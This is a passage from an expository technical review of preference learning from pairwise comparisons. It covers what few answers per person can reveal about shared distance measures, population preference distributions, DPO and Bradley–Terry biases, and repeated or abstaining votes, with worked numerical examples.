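where M₁₁ and M₂₂ are the diagonal entries and M₁₂ is the interaction. This equals 2 for the identity matrix and 5 for diag(4, 1), so her third answer separates them. M has three unknown entries, so two more people who each answer three questions can supply the remaining equations, provided that their third questions differ suitably from hers.

Xu and Davenport derived the general form of this calculation for a single person. They solved for the person's ideal point in terms of M and substituted it back, which left only equations about M. If the feature differences are independent, the first d answers leave no equations about M, because fitting the ideal point uses all of them. Each further answer can add one.

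With 50 features and exact strengths, 50 answers each from a billion people give no information about M if the items are in general position. But 51 answers each from 1,275 people are enough to determine M. Wang and colleagues prove this by having everyone answer the same 50 questions plus one that is different for each person. For any given M, the answers to the shared questions determine v, and the extra answer gives an equation that M must satisfy.

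The number of questions can overstate the surplus. Suppose someone compares every pair among 51 responses, which takes 1,275 questions. If the strength for A against B is 2 and the strength for B against C is 3, then the strength for A against C must be 5. All 1,275 strengths therefore follow from 50 of them. With 50 features and items in general position, the full set of answers is still consistent with every possible M.

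The same principle explains why, in the previous section, r comparisons per person could not reveal r shared factors but r + 1 could. In both models, the system can learn about the shared part only when a person gives more answers than are needed to fit that person's own unknowns.

Making the shared part simpler does not necessarily help. Suppose we know that features never interact, so M has only d unknown weights. The identity matrix and diag(4, 1) both satisfy this assumption, but the two answers still cannot distinguish them. Reducing the number of unknowns for each person does help.

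Canal and colleagues do this by assuming that M has low rank, meaning that only r combinations of features affect distance. Once those combinations are known, each person's v has only r free coordinates. The number of answers needed per person falls to the order of r + dr/K, the same as for r shared factors in a linear utility. Their proof requires at least on the order of d² people, which is over nine million for 3,072 features, though they believe that on the order of d would suffice. The low-rank assumption also cannot be checked from the answers when each person answers at most d questions about items in general position, because matrices of full rank fit just as well.

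### How far the impossibility extends

The theorem allows ideal points to be anywhere, which makes it easy to fit a wrong M, but in practice we might know that they stay within some range. Suppose that in the two-feature example everyone's ideal point lies between 0 and 1 on each feature, the true M is the identity, and the alternative is diag(c, 1). Under the alternative, someone who reports a strength of s between (0, 0) and (2, 0) must have a first coordinate of 1 − s/(4c). A person whose true first coordinate is 0 reports a strength of 4, which rules out any c below 1 because the coordinate would be negative. Larger values such as c = 4 remain possible, and so does c = 400, which places everyone's first coordinate very close to 1. In this example, the known range therefore rules out only matrices that give the first feature too little weight.

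A common distribution of ideal points makes much more difference when questions are assigned at random. In the one-feature example from the first section, the true M is 1 and everyone's ideal point is at 0. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each person compares 0 with 1 or 0 with 2. The first group reports a strength of 1, and the second reports 4. A false M of 2 can reproduce these reports only if everyone in the first group has an ideal point at 0.25 and everyone in the second has one at 0.5. We can reject this explanation because a coin toss does not depend on people's ideal points. More generally, if the two groups have the same average ideal point, the second group's average strength minus twice the first group's equals 2M, so one answer per person is enough to learn M.

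The same reasoning works for A-or-B answers when there are several features. Suppose B has one unit more than A of both features, and a second version of the question gives both items one unit more of the first feature and one unit less of the second. If M is the identity matrix, the boundary between people who prefer A and people who prefer B stays in the same place, so nobody's preference changes. If M is diag(4, 1), the boundary moves and more people prefer A, as long as some ideal points lie between the old boundary and the new one. Giving each person one version at random and comparing the shares who choose A would therefore distinguish these matrices. With enough different pairs, this method can determine all of M except its overall scale, which does not affect a consistent person's choices.

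The theorem remains correct because it allows false explanations in which each person's ideal point depends on the questions that person received. It shows that the answers alone do not determine M without some assumption about how ideal points are distributed. In the abstract of the published version, Wang and colleagues write that so few comparisons "may not reveal any information" about the distance measure. This is more accurate than another version of the paper, which flatly denies that they reveal any.

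For linear utility, where there is no unknown M, *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that if people come from one distribution and the questions point in random directions, one answer from each person identifies the population's average weights. Two answers from each person identify the whole distribution of weights.

Logs from chat sites may violate the condition that questions are independent of taste. Users write their own prompts, so someone who cares about working code will compare pieces of code, while someone who cares about style may compare poems. Treating these questions as random could make a difference between groups of users look like a feature of the shared distance measure M. Even if a system learns M correctly, fewer than d answers from a person leave their ideal point unknown in some directions.

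Chen and colleagues restrict the ideal points to blends of a few shared prototypes. With three prototypes, each person has only two free weights because the weights add up to 1, so a third answer could provide information about what is shared. The method learns a transformation of the language model's representation instead of M, so that ordinary distance works in the transformed space. Like shared factors, the prototypes reduce the number of answers needed but work less well for people who do not fit them.

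### Learning the distance measure in pieces

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that relies on the choice of items and leaves ideal points unrestricted. General position is a condition on the items, and violating it can help. In the earlier example, the person compared (0, 0) with (2, 0). If her second question had compared (0, 0) with (1.2, 0), the three items would have been on a line. Multiplying her first strength by 0.6 and subtracting the second gives 0.96 × M₁₁, so two answers are enough to determine the weight on the first feature.

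This works because only one coordinate of her ideal point matters when the items are on a line. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if all the compared items lie in a subspace with r dimensions (a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the origin), a person whose ideal point is outside it answers exactly like someone with a "phantom" ideal point inside it. The person then has r unknowns instead of d, so the surplus begins with answer r + 1.

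Their method has two stages:

1. For each subspace, pool the answers of people who compared items in it, and learn the distances between points in that subspace. These distances depend on r(r+1)/2 numbers.
2. Find the single matrix M that agrees with the distances in all the subspaces, by solving a system of linear equations.

With two features, for example, one group can compare items along the first feature, another along the second, and a third along the diagonal where both features are equal. Their comparisons reveal M₁₁, M₂₂ and M₁₁ + 2M₁₂ + M₂₂, which together determine M. Geometrically, the points at distance 1 from the origin form an ellipse. Comparisons along a line reveal where the ellipse crosses that line, and three such lines are enough to fix the ellipse's shape.

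For exact strengths, Wang and colleagues prove that two conditions are necessary and sufficient. Each subspace must contain a rich enough set of items, which on a line means at least three different ones. The subspaces must also vary enough to determine every entry of M. A line gives one number, so at least d(d+1)/2 lines are necessary. A plane gives up to three, so about a third as many planes can be enough.

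With 50 features, 1,275 suitable lines are enough to determine M. Each line needs two exact answers, which can come from one person, so 1,275 people can provide all 2,550. When the items are in general position, even 50 exact answers from each of those people give no information about M.

A-or-B answers are much less informative when the items lie on a line. For a given ideal point, a consistent person chooses the item nearer to it whatever weight M gives to that direction. Only the pattern of mistakes can reveal the weight, so the method depends on the noise model. When the items lie in a plane, consistent choices can reveal the shape of the distance measure but not its scale.

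For noisy choices, Wang and colleagues fit the distances in each subspace by maximum likelihood and combine them by least squares. Their error bound for the full matrix grows with the errors in the subspaces, and it also grows when the subspaces barely cover some part of M. Within one subspace, the bound on the squared error is of order

√((r + r²/K)/m).

Adding people reduces this expression only slightly once K is much larger than r. With r = 1 and four answers each, it falls from 0.52 with ten people to 0.50 with a million. This is an upper bound, so the actual error may shrink further. But each new person adds an unknown ideal point, so maximum likelihood can remain biased however many people take part. Wang and colleagues note that this bias can dominate the error bound but becomes small when each person gives enough answers.

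Wang and colleagues tested the method only on simulated people. In the main experiments there were up to ten features, all the items lay on random lines, and answers followed a logistic noise model. Ten features require at least 55 lines, and the first experiment used 80. Accuracy improved with more answers per person, and they judged the results good even with two answers each. In the second experiment, 60 people per line gave four answers each. The estimate became reasonably accurate once the number of lines exceeded d(d+1)/2 for d features. With 80 lines, that is 4,800 people and 19,200 answers to estimate the 55 entries of M.

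The method also performed well when the simulated people made fewer mistakes than it assumed, or none at all. The result with no mistakes is surprising because consistent choices on a line carry so little information about M. One possible reason is that the researchers used knowledge of the true values to limit the size of the estimates. On a line, the size of the restricted distance measure is the number the method has to learn, so these limits could have provided part of the answer.

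In a third experiment, the items were close to the lines but not exactly on them. The method first moved each item to the nearest point on an estimated line. It recovered M well when the items were close to the lines, but it may become inaccurate as they spread farther away.

Wang and colleagues leave finding suitable subspaces in real representations and testing the method on human preferences to future work. A developer could try to create such a subspace by writing the same response at three lengths, which would put the versions on a line if nothing else changed. The original response need not be at the origin, because its position changes only the part of the answer that the person's own unknown absorbs. But for a language model with 3,072 features, M has about 4.7 million entries. If each person gives five answers, a subspace can have at most four dimensions and supplies at most ten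 of the numbers needed to determine M. The method would therefore require more than 470,000 subspaces.

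## What a few answers per person reveal about a population

A system can use other people's answers to form a starting guess about a newcomer, but only to the extent that those answers reveal how preferences are distributed in the population. In *Learning Preference Distributions From Pairwise Comparisons*, Tatli, Chen and Vinayak argue that in many applications, learning this distribution is more useful than learning each individual's preferences.

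*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives an example with coins that also applies to people. Suppose many people answer the same A-or-B question twice, and a newcomer chooses A both times. If a quarter of the others chose A twice, a quarter chose B twice and half chose each once, then almost everyone must be close to indifferent, because if people had stronger preferences, more of them would have given the same answer twice. The newcomer's two As are then probably luck, and she is about as likely to choose B next time as A. But if half of the others chose A twice and half chose B twice, she will almost certainly choose A again, even though her own answers are the same as before.

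### One answer from each person

One answer each does not even show which of two responses has the higher average utility. Here are two populations in which A wins 52 per cent of the votes:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How often people choose A | everyone: 60 − 8 = 52% of the time | 47 in 55 people: 60% of the time; 8 in 55 people: 5% |
| A's share of single votes | 52% | 52% |
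| Average utility gap, A minus B | +0.080 | −0.082 |
| People who choose A twice | 27.0% | 30.8% |
| People who choose each once | 49.9% | 42.4% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, choosing A 60 per cent of the time corresponds to a utility gap of 0.405, and choosing it 5 per cent of the time to a gap of −2.944. The minority in Population 2 dislikes A strongly enough to make the average gap negative. Even a billion people answering once each would produce the same data in both populations. A developer who knew that the real population was one of these two could identify it from two answers each from about 500 people, with a 5 per cent chance of error either way.

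Single votes fail to reveal average utility because a vote share is an average of probabilities, and the logistic function that turns utility gaps into probabilities flattens as the gaps grow. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an extreme example. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer A to B by a utility gap of 1 and the rest prefer B by a gap of M. As M grows, A's average utility relative to B falls without limit, but A still wins more than 51 per cent of the votes.

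In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give a general proof that no method can learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous data if there are at least two responses and two types of people, and choice probabilities depend continuously on utility gaps. They credit earlier versions of the result to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell and to Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang. The proof does not address how much utility a population can lose as a result, which social choice theorists call distortion.

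Shirali and colleagues show that choosing a different target, such as the utility of the worst-off type, makes matters worse. Choices do not reveal the level of anyone's utilities, so they do not show which type is worst off, and the same data would support different rankings. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the types' utilities (plus a constant) avoid this problem. The plain average weights everyone equally. Shirali and colleagues add that the choice of weights is a social and political question.

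Developers usually fit one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes, or use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. With unlimited data, DPO in effect ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of votes that a response wins against the alternatives in the dataset. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types judge summaries:

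| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility, but it wins 50.3 per cent of the votes against either of the others, so DPO favours it. The Borda count also depends on which alternatives people saw. Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities for political groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, and found that changing the mix of alternatives could change the Borda ranking for 20 per cent of the questions.

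Aouad and colleagues explain the same bias by how much each person influences the fit. For a linear utility and normally distributed feature differences, they prove that the standard fit has the same direction as a weighted average of everyone's weight vectors. A person's influence on that average is the mean of p(1 − p) over the questions, where p is their chance of choosing A, so people who are nearly indifferent count most. If the two groups in Population 2 had weights of 0.405 and −2.944 on a single feature, each member of the minority would count about half as much as each member of the majority, and the fitted weight would have the opposite sign from the population's unweighted average.

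If utility is linear, the developer can also avoid the problem by asking about smaller differences, because the logistic function is almost straight near zero. If the developer can write versions of A and B whose features differ by only a tenth as much, the gaps in Population 2 shrink to 0.041 and −0.294, and A's share of the vote falls to 49.8 per cent, which gives the correct sign. In Population 1 the share would be 50.2 per cent. Telling these shares apart with 5 per cent error either way takes about 170,000 single votes, and the method fails if utility does not shrink in proportion to the difference. Still, the example shows how varied questions can make one answer per person sufficient under linear utility, as in the result by Ge, Halpern and colleagues in the previous section.

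### What m answers each can reveal

Two answers each separate Populations 1 and 2, but they are not enough in general:

| | Population 3 | Population 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One third of people choose A | 95% of the time | 5% of the time |
| The other two thirds choose A | 27.5% of the time | 72.5% of the time |
| People who choose A twice | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| People who choose B twice | 35.1% | 35.1% |
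| Average utility gap, A minus B | +0.335 | −0.335 |
| People who choose A three times | 30.0% | 25.4% |

The two populations have average utilities with opposite signs, but two answers per person are not enough to tell which population is real, no matter how many people answer. Telling them apart becomes possible when each person gives a third answer.

If someone chooses A with probability p, the chance of a particular record with s As among m answers is p^s(1 − p)^(m−s). This is a polynomial in p of degree m, so its average over the population depends only on the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^m, which are the first m moments of the distribution of p. Two populations with the same first m moments therefore produce the same distribution of records and can't be told apart, however many people answer.

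This also limits how well a system can use the population's answers to predict a newcomer's. The probability that a newcomer who has chosen A twice will choose it again is the average of p³ divided by the average of p². This probability is 85 per cent in Population 3 and 72 per cent in Population 4, so two answers from each person in the population do not determine it. In general, m answers from each person determine the correct prediction only for a newcomer who has given fewer than m answers.

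Tian and colleagues estimate the moments directly. To estimate the average of p², for example, they compute, for each person, the share of pairs of answers in which both are A. Someone who chose A three times out of five has 3 such pairs out of 10 and contributes 0.3. Averaging these shares over people gives an unbiased estimate. They then search for a distribution whose moments match the estimates.

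Tian and colleagues measure the error by the earth mover's distance, the average amount by which people's probabilities would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. Populations 3 and 4 are 0.3 apart, so any single estimate is at least 0.15 away from one of them. For any m, Tian and colleagues describe two distributions that share their first m moments and are at least 1/(2m) apart. With m answers per person, no method can therefore guarantee an average error below 1/(4m), even with unlimited people. For five answers, this limit is 0.05.

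With enough people, it is possible to estimate the distribution of preferences with an error of order 1/m, where m is the number of answers per person. A simpler method treats each person's observed share of As as their true probability of choosing A and draws a histogram. *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024) gives this method's error as order 1/√m + 1/√K, where K is the number of people. If everyone is exactly indifferent and answers five times, the histogram is off by 0.19 on average, because chance makes people look more different than they are.

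The better rate can require a very large population. The guarantee by Tian and colleagues includes a term that grows roughly as 3^m, where m is the number of answers per person, and shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of people. With five answers each, bringing that term below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence takes more than two billion people. The guarantee is an upper bound, so fewer people may be enough, and Tian and colleagues report that the method works well on real datasets.

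*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) analyses another method, which chooses the distribution that makes the observed records most likely. This method also reaches an error of order 1/m as long as m is below some constant times log K. For larger m, up to a limit that depends on K, the error is of order 1/√(m log K), and the paper proves that no method can improve on this rate. In this range, going from a million people to a billion reduces the error by only about 18 per cent.

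### Where the ideal points are

All these results concern one question at a time. Tatli and colleagues ask what one answer per person reveals when different people answer different questions about the same items. They assume the ideal point model with known item positions and ordinary distance, and that people answer with perfect consistency.

On a line, one answer per person is enough to learn what share of people are in each region that the midpoints define. The share who prefer the left-hand item of a pair is the share whose ideal points are to the left of the pair's midpoint. If 30 per cent of people are to the left of one midpoint and 45 per cent are to the left of the next, 15 per cent are in between. With ten items, asking a different random sample about each of the 45 pairs reveals what share of people have each of the 46 possible rankings.

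In two or more dimensions, this no longer works. Suppose one question separates people who want long responses from people who want short ones, another separates formal tastes from informal ones, and each splits the population in half. Everyone who wants long responses might also want formal ones, or the two tastes might be unrelated. If each person answers only one question, the answers fit both possibilities. For ten items in a plane, Tatli and colleagues' result means that all the vote shares give only 46 independent equations for determining the share of people in each of 916 regions.

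The shares still limit how many people can hold any combination of preferences. If 60 per cent of people want long responses and 70 per cent want formal ones, then between 30 and 60 per cent want both. Tatli and colleagues derive bounds of this kind for every region. To get a single estimate, they add a penalty that favours smooth changes between neighbouring regions, after allowing for the regions' sizes. The penalty guarantees a unique answer, but when several distributions fit the data equally well, the penalty determines which one is chosen. A prior built this way could therefore wrongly predict that a newcomer who likes long responses will also like formal ones.

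Asking each person the same questions several times would help. Tian and colleagues extend their method to people who give m answers to each of several questions, and recover the joint distribution of their choice probabilities with an error that again falls as 1/m. But the number of people needed grows quickly with the number of questions.

### How many repeats a ranking needs

Chatbots can be ranked by average utility without knowing the whole distribution, and Aiyer and Shao study how many repeated answers this requires. In their model, a user with a particular task compares the same two chatbots m times, and the answers are independent given that user's utilities. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the inverse temperature β is known. When two chatbots' utilities differ by 1, the largest possible gap, the better one wins 73 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 95 per cent with β = 3. The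 smallest difference in average utility between any two chatbots is ε. Aiyer and Shao look for the smallest m that allows a correct ranking from some finite number of users, whatever the population.

The naive method estimates each user's utility gap by maximum likelihood, keeps the estimate between −1 and 1, and averages over users. Its estimates are biased because, for a user whose true gap is 1, chance can push the estimate below 1 but never above it. This bias is of order 1/√m, and adding users does not reduce it. Aiyer and Shao prove that the naive method therefore needs on the order of 1/ε² repeats.

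A better method starts from a series for the gap between two utilities:

gap = (1/β) · [(p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …], where q = 1 − p.

The chance that a user chooses A in each of k answers is p^k, and the chance of k Bs is q^k, so m answers are enough to estimate the first m terms without bias. If A wins W times out of m, the estimated gap is (H_W − H_(m−W))/β, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H₀ = 0. With β = 1, a user who chooses A four times out of five gets an estimate of 1.08, and one who chooses it every time gets 2.28. Neither is a good estimate for that user, but the errors largely cancel when averaged over many users.

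The bias that remains comes from the missing terms, which shrink exponentially as m grows. For β = 1, Aiyer and Shao's formula gives an upper bound of 0.19 with 5 answers, 0.022 with 10 and 0.0005 with 20. The number of repeats needed is therefore only of order log(1/ε). Decisive people require more repeats because their terms shrink more slowly. For β = 3, it takes about 50 answers to lower the bound to 0.022.

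No method can do better than order log(1/ε). The data depend on p only through polynomials of degree m, but the utility gap is a logarithm, log(p/q)/β, and no polynomial matches it exactly. Aiyer and Shao find the points where the best polynomial of degree m misses by the most, alternately too high and too low. By dividing people among these points in suitable proportions, they construct two populations with the same first m moments but average gaps of opposite sign. Populations 3 and 4 follow the same pattern. The average gaps are at least as large as the polynomial's worst error, which is at least

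2r^k/(βk), where r = tanh(β/4) and k is the smallest odd number greater than m.

For a given number of answers, this formula gives a difference in average utility below which no method can guarantee the right ranking:

| Answers per user | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.0098 | 0.057 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.00035 | 0.014 |
| 5 or 6 | 0.000015 | 0.0040 |

These are lower bounds, so rankings can also fail at somewhat larger differences. The bounds fall quickly when β = 1, because nobody's preferences are strong enough to reach the flat part of the logistic curve. The results also assume that β is known and the same for everyone. If β varied from person to person, the same choice probabilities could correspond to different utilities.

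Most users do not need to answer many times. Aiyer and Shao's Russian roulette method, named after an older technique for estimating infinite sums, sets a random number of questions for each user. It gives extra weight to the later terms of the series to compensate for users who stopped before reaching them. With their settings for β = 1, about 57 per cent of users answer only once, and the average number of answers per user stays below 2.5 however small ε is. Some users must still answer many times, so the lower bound still applies to the largest number of answers from any one user.

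In their main experiments, Aiyer and Shao calculated how many repeats each method needs if the number of users is unlimited. They tried only certain values of m, all with β = 1, and ranked five chatbots:

| Population | ε | Naive method | Series method | Randomised method, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, strongest disagreement | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Invented, strongest disagreement | 0.015 | 512 | 4 | 1.84 |
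| Invented, strongest disagreement | 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 | 2.24 |
| Based on Arena, actual mix of prompts | 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Based on Arena, hardest mix of prompts | 0.005 | 96 | 4 | 1.84 |

For the last two rows, Aiyer and Shao grouped prompts from Chatbot Arena into 30 clusters and used the votes in each cluster to estimate how the chatbots' relative quality varied. With the actual mix of prompts, one answer per person was enough. Problems appeared only when the mix was at least 90 per cent of the way towards one designed to mislead the naive method. This is somewhat reassuring about the worst case, but each cluster averages over many users, which hides disagreement between individuals. Aiyer and Shao also set the average utilities themselves.

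Even a method that avoids bias has random error, and removing it takes many users. In the hardest Arena-based population, with up to 32 answers per user, the series method found the correct ranking in 60 per cent of simulations with 100,000 users and in nearly all with a million. The randomised method found it in 9 per cent with 100,000 users and 64 per cent with a million. The naive method almost never found it, and adding users only made it produce the wrong ranking more consistently.

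### Linking answers without repeating questions

Users rarely answer the same question several times, but a dataset can record which answers came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues use such links to improve DPO. If people's gaps have mean ḡ and variance V, then A's share of the vote is approximately

σ(ḡ) + ½σ″(ḡ)V,

where σ is the logistic function and σ″ is its second derivative. DPO in effect ignores the second term. Anonymous data cannot supply V, at least for methods that minimise a loss added up over data points, which include most methods in practical use.

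Two linked answers per person are enough to estimate V. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict the probability that one person gives a particular pair of answers to two questions, then apply it to the same question twice. This gives the average of p², where p is a person's probability of choosing a given answer. Subtracting the square of the average of p gives the variance of p across people, and dividing that by the square of the logistic function's slope at ḡ gives an estimate of V. No one has to answer a question twice, but the model must extrapolate correctly from pairs of different questions.

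The correction works best when people disagree only moderately. In Population 2, A's share of the vote gives an estimated gap of 0.080. The correction raises this to about 0.094, further from the true average of −0.082, because the strong minority is too far from the average for a formula based on the variance alone. The correction helped in a small simulation with three types, where plain DPO favoured a compromise and the corrected version shifted towards the responses with the highest average utility. It worked better when Shirali and colleagues made it stronger than the theory prescribes.

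An answer from every type to each question is enough to remove the bias completely. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that everyone chooses A rather than B are the product of the individual odds, so their logarithm is the sum of each person's utility gap between A and B. Suppose one person chooses A 60 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent. They agree on A 3 per cent of the time and on B 38 per cent. The logarithm of 3/38 is −2.54, which is the sum of their gaps, 0.405 and −2.944. Training only on unanimous answers, with an adjustment for the number of types, therefore recovers the average utility.

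This method requires knowing each person's type. Random groups would not work, because their chance of being unanimous would depend only on A's overall share of the vote. The method also wastes data, because it uses only unanimous answers. If everyone is nearly indifferent, three types agree about a quarter of the time, but ten types agree only 0.2 per cent of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no loss function of the kind they consider can use the answers on which types disagree and still recover the best policy for average utility. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results, which requires more computing and enough data from each type.

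One experiment tested training on unanimous answers with Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, and prompts and responses from Anthropic's HH dataset. The simulated users cared only about length, with one type preferring long texts, one short and one medium. A standard reward model, trained on one answer per question from a random type, agreed with the average utility on 89.6 per cent of test pairs. A reward model trained on unanimous answers agreed on 93.9 per cent. For DPO, the figures were 67.4 and 71.7 per cent.

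The second reward model had much richer data. For each question, the researchers resampled answers from all three types until they agreed, so each label took at least three simulated answers, and often more. Unanimous answers are also less noisy than single ones. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the 4.3-point gain came from removing the bias, or whether the method would beat the standard one with the same number of answers.

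### Assuming that disagreement is symmetric

Aouad and colleagues need only one anonymous answer per person, but they assume that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. For each person who likes A more than average, someone else must like it less than average by the same amount. This assumption holds in many economic models of choice, including those in which people's weights follow a normal distribution.

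Under symmetry, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility. Suppose the average utility gap between responses A and B is zero. Each person who leans towards A has a counterpart who leans equally towards B, so the vote splits evenly. Raising everyone's gap by the same amount makes everyone more likely to choose A, which gives A a majority, and lowering it gives B a majority.

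The sign estimator uses this fact by choosing the utility function that agrees with as many votes as possible. The standard method also fits the size of each majority, and it can be biased even when disagreement is symmetric. For linear utilities, Aouad and colleagues prove that the sign estimator's error in the direction of the average weights shrinks as K^(−1/3), where K is the number of people, so halving the error takes eight times as many people. They report a rate of K^(−1/d) for the best earlier methods of similar generality, where d is the number of features. With 50 features, halving the error at that rate would take about a quadrillion times as many people.

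*The Sign Estimator* also tests its method on digital twins, simulated people calibrated to real users, without making the twins' preferences symmetric. The angle between the estimated and true average weights fell from 63 degrees with the standard method to 41 degrees, and disagreement with the population's average preferences fell from 12 to 8 per cent. The paper's 2026 conference version also reports better predictions on real human feedback. Real feedback can be used to check how well a method predicts choices, but not whether it has found the true average utility, which no one observes.

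A few answers per person cannot confirm that disagreement is symmetric. It is symmetric in Population 1 but not in Population 2, yet A gets 52 per cent of single votes in both. The sign estimator would therefore choose A in both and be wrong in Population 2. Even two answers per person are not always enough to check this assumption. If half of a population chose A 82 per cent of the time and the other half chose it 18 per cent of the time, disagreement would be symmetric and the average gap would be zero. Their pairs of answers would match those from Populations 3 and 4 to within rounding.

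## What repeated answers, abstentions and three-way rankings add

Suppose 1,000 people each compare responses A and B once, and 500 choose A. Everyone may waver between the two, or there may be two camps with firm and opposite preferences. Or nobody may have been able to rank the responses, and people clicked at random because the site required an answer. A developer could reasonably give everyone the same response in the first case, personalise in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

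According to Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, such votes determine one number for each prompt and pair of responses compared, the share of votes in which one response beats the other. Anything further, such as a utility for each response, comes from a model fitted to these shares.

The shares fit a Bradley–Terry model only if the odds multiply. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, then A must beat C by 4 to 1. A population of different people usually breaks this rule, even if each person follows the model. Suppose half the population chooses A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time each, and therefore A over C 98.8 per cent of the time. The other half is indifferent. The shares for the whole population are then 70, 70 and 74 per cent, but the rule requires 84 per cent for A against C.

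Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, fitting a Bradley–Terry model finds the closest shares that obey the rule, giving more weight to pairs that people compared more often. If the three pairs are equally common, the fit predicts 66, 66 and 79 per cent. If people rarely compare A with C, it predicts close to 70, 70 and 84. The fitted utilities therefore depend partly on which pairs the developer chose to show. The misfit shows that a single Bradley–Terry model is wrong, but it doesn't show that two kinds of people are the reason.

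A perfect fit does not show much about people either. The shares also obey the rule whenever the winning and losing responses come independently from two separate sources. For example, a developer might label everything from a strong language model "preferred" and everything from a weak one "rejected", without anyone comparing the responses. The fitted scores then measure how much more often the strong model writes a given response than the weak one does.

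### What a forced vote leaves open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, a workshop paper, work out how much a forced vote leaves undetermined. In their model, a person asked about A and B may favour A, favour B or favour neither, whether because of a tie, a refusal or an inability to compare them. Each person has a fixed chance of each outcome. Call the chance that she favours A minus the chance that she favours B her lean, which runs from −1 to 1. Three numbers then describe the population:

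- The average direction, μ, is the average lean.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of the lean across people.
- The non-binary mass, α, is the average chance of favouring neither.

If the site forces a choice, the model assumes that people who favour neither toss a fair coin. A's share of the vote is then (1 + μ)/2, so the votes determine μ. Saravanan and colleagues prove that τ and α can still take any values that satisfy

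0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

The first limit holds because someone who favours neither 30 per cent of the time can have a lean of at most 0.7 in either direction. Averaging over people limits the absolute value of μ to 1 − α. For the second limit, the square of a number between −1 and 1 is never larger than its absolute value, so the average squared lean is also at most 1 − α. Subtracting μ² gives the limit on the variance. Persistent disagreement reaches this limit when each person always gives the same answer, whether A, B or neither. It is zero when everyone is alike, and mixing the two kinds of population produces every value in between.

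For the 50–50 split, the three explanations look like this:

| | Everyone wavers | Two firm camps | Nobody can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average direction, μ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persistent disagreement, τ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-binary mass, α | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A's share of forced votes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| People who contradict themselves when asked twice | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| People who abstain if they can | 0% | 0% | 100% |

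An uneven vote can be just as ambiguous. If A wins 70 per cent, everyone may choose A 70 per cent of the time, or 70 per cent of people may always choose it. Or 40 per cent may always choose A while the other 60 per cent choose between A and B at random with equal probability. The ambiguity shrinks only when the vote is nearly unanimous. If A wins 95 per cent, α is at most 0.1 and τ at most 0.19.

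### Asking the same person twice

Repeated questions reveal τ. If we count A as +1 and B as −1, the product of two answers is 1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, so the probability that they differ is (1 − average product)/2.

1. For two people chosen at random, the answers are unrelated and the average product is μ². They differ with probability (1 − μ²)/2.
2. For one person asked twice, the average product is the square of her lean. Over the whole population this averages μ² + τ, so the two answers differ with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2.
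3. Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves τ/2.

The rate at which two random people disagree, minus the rate at which one person asked twice gives different answers, is therefore half of the persistent disagreement, τ. If A wins 70 per cent of the vote, two random people disagree 42 per cent of the time. If people asked twice contradict themselves 32 per cent of the time, the difference is 10 percentage points, so τ is 0.2.

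τ does not determine the sign of the average utility, even together with μ and α. Populations 3 and 4 in the previous section both have μ = 0, τ = 0.405 and α = 0, but their average utilities have opposite signs. τ also does not show why people differ. If some annotators take "better" to mean more accurate and others take it to mean easier to read, their answers differ as persistently as if they had different values.

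Estimating τ takes many people, though only two answers from each. Saravanan and colleagues consider a rule under which a developer asks for richer feedback if α is above a threshold, personalises if only τ is above its threshold, and otherwise treats disagreement as noise. If both numbers are at least 0.13 from their thresholds, guaranteeing the correct choice for one question with 95 per cent confidence requires about 9,100 repeated pairs of answers, 36,000 single votes and 570 answers with an option to abstain. These figures are very conservative. With an evenly split vote, a threshold of 0.15 and a true τ of 0.02, a normal approximation suggests that about 160 repeated pairs and a few hundred single votes would be enough to place τ on the correct side of its threshold 95 per cent of the time. Even that many answers would be impractical to collect for a chatbot if every question is new,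 so a developer would have to combine evidence across similar questions.

The calculation also assumes that, given a person's lean, her second answer is independent of her first. But people who remember their first answer may repeat it. If everyone wavers equally between A and B, but 30 per cent copy their earlier answer, contradictions fall from 50 to 35 per cent and τ appears to be 0.3 instead of 0. A developer would then see camps where there are none. Waiting longer between the questions would weaken the memory but give tastes time to change, which makes real camps look like noise. The developer could instead ask about two different pairs that vary in the same way, but would then need a model to link them, as in the method by Shirali and colleagues.

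If a person will answer only five questions, repeating one uses up a fifth of them without testing a new direction of taste. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeats from a smaller subset of the data, which makes sense because τ describes the population rather than the individual.

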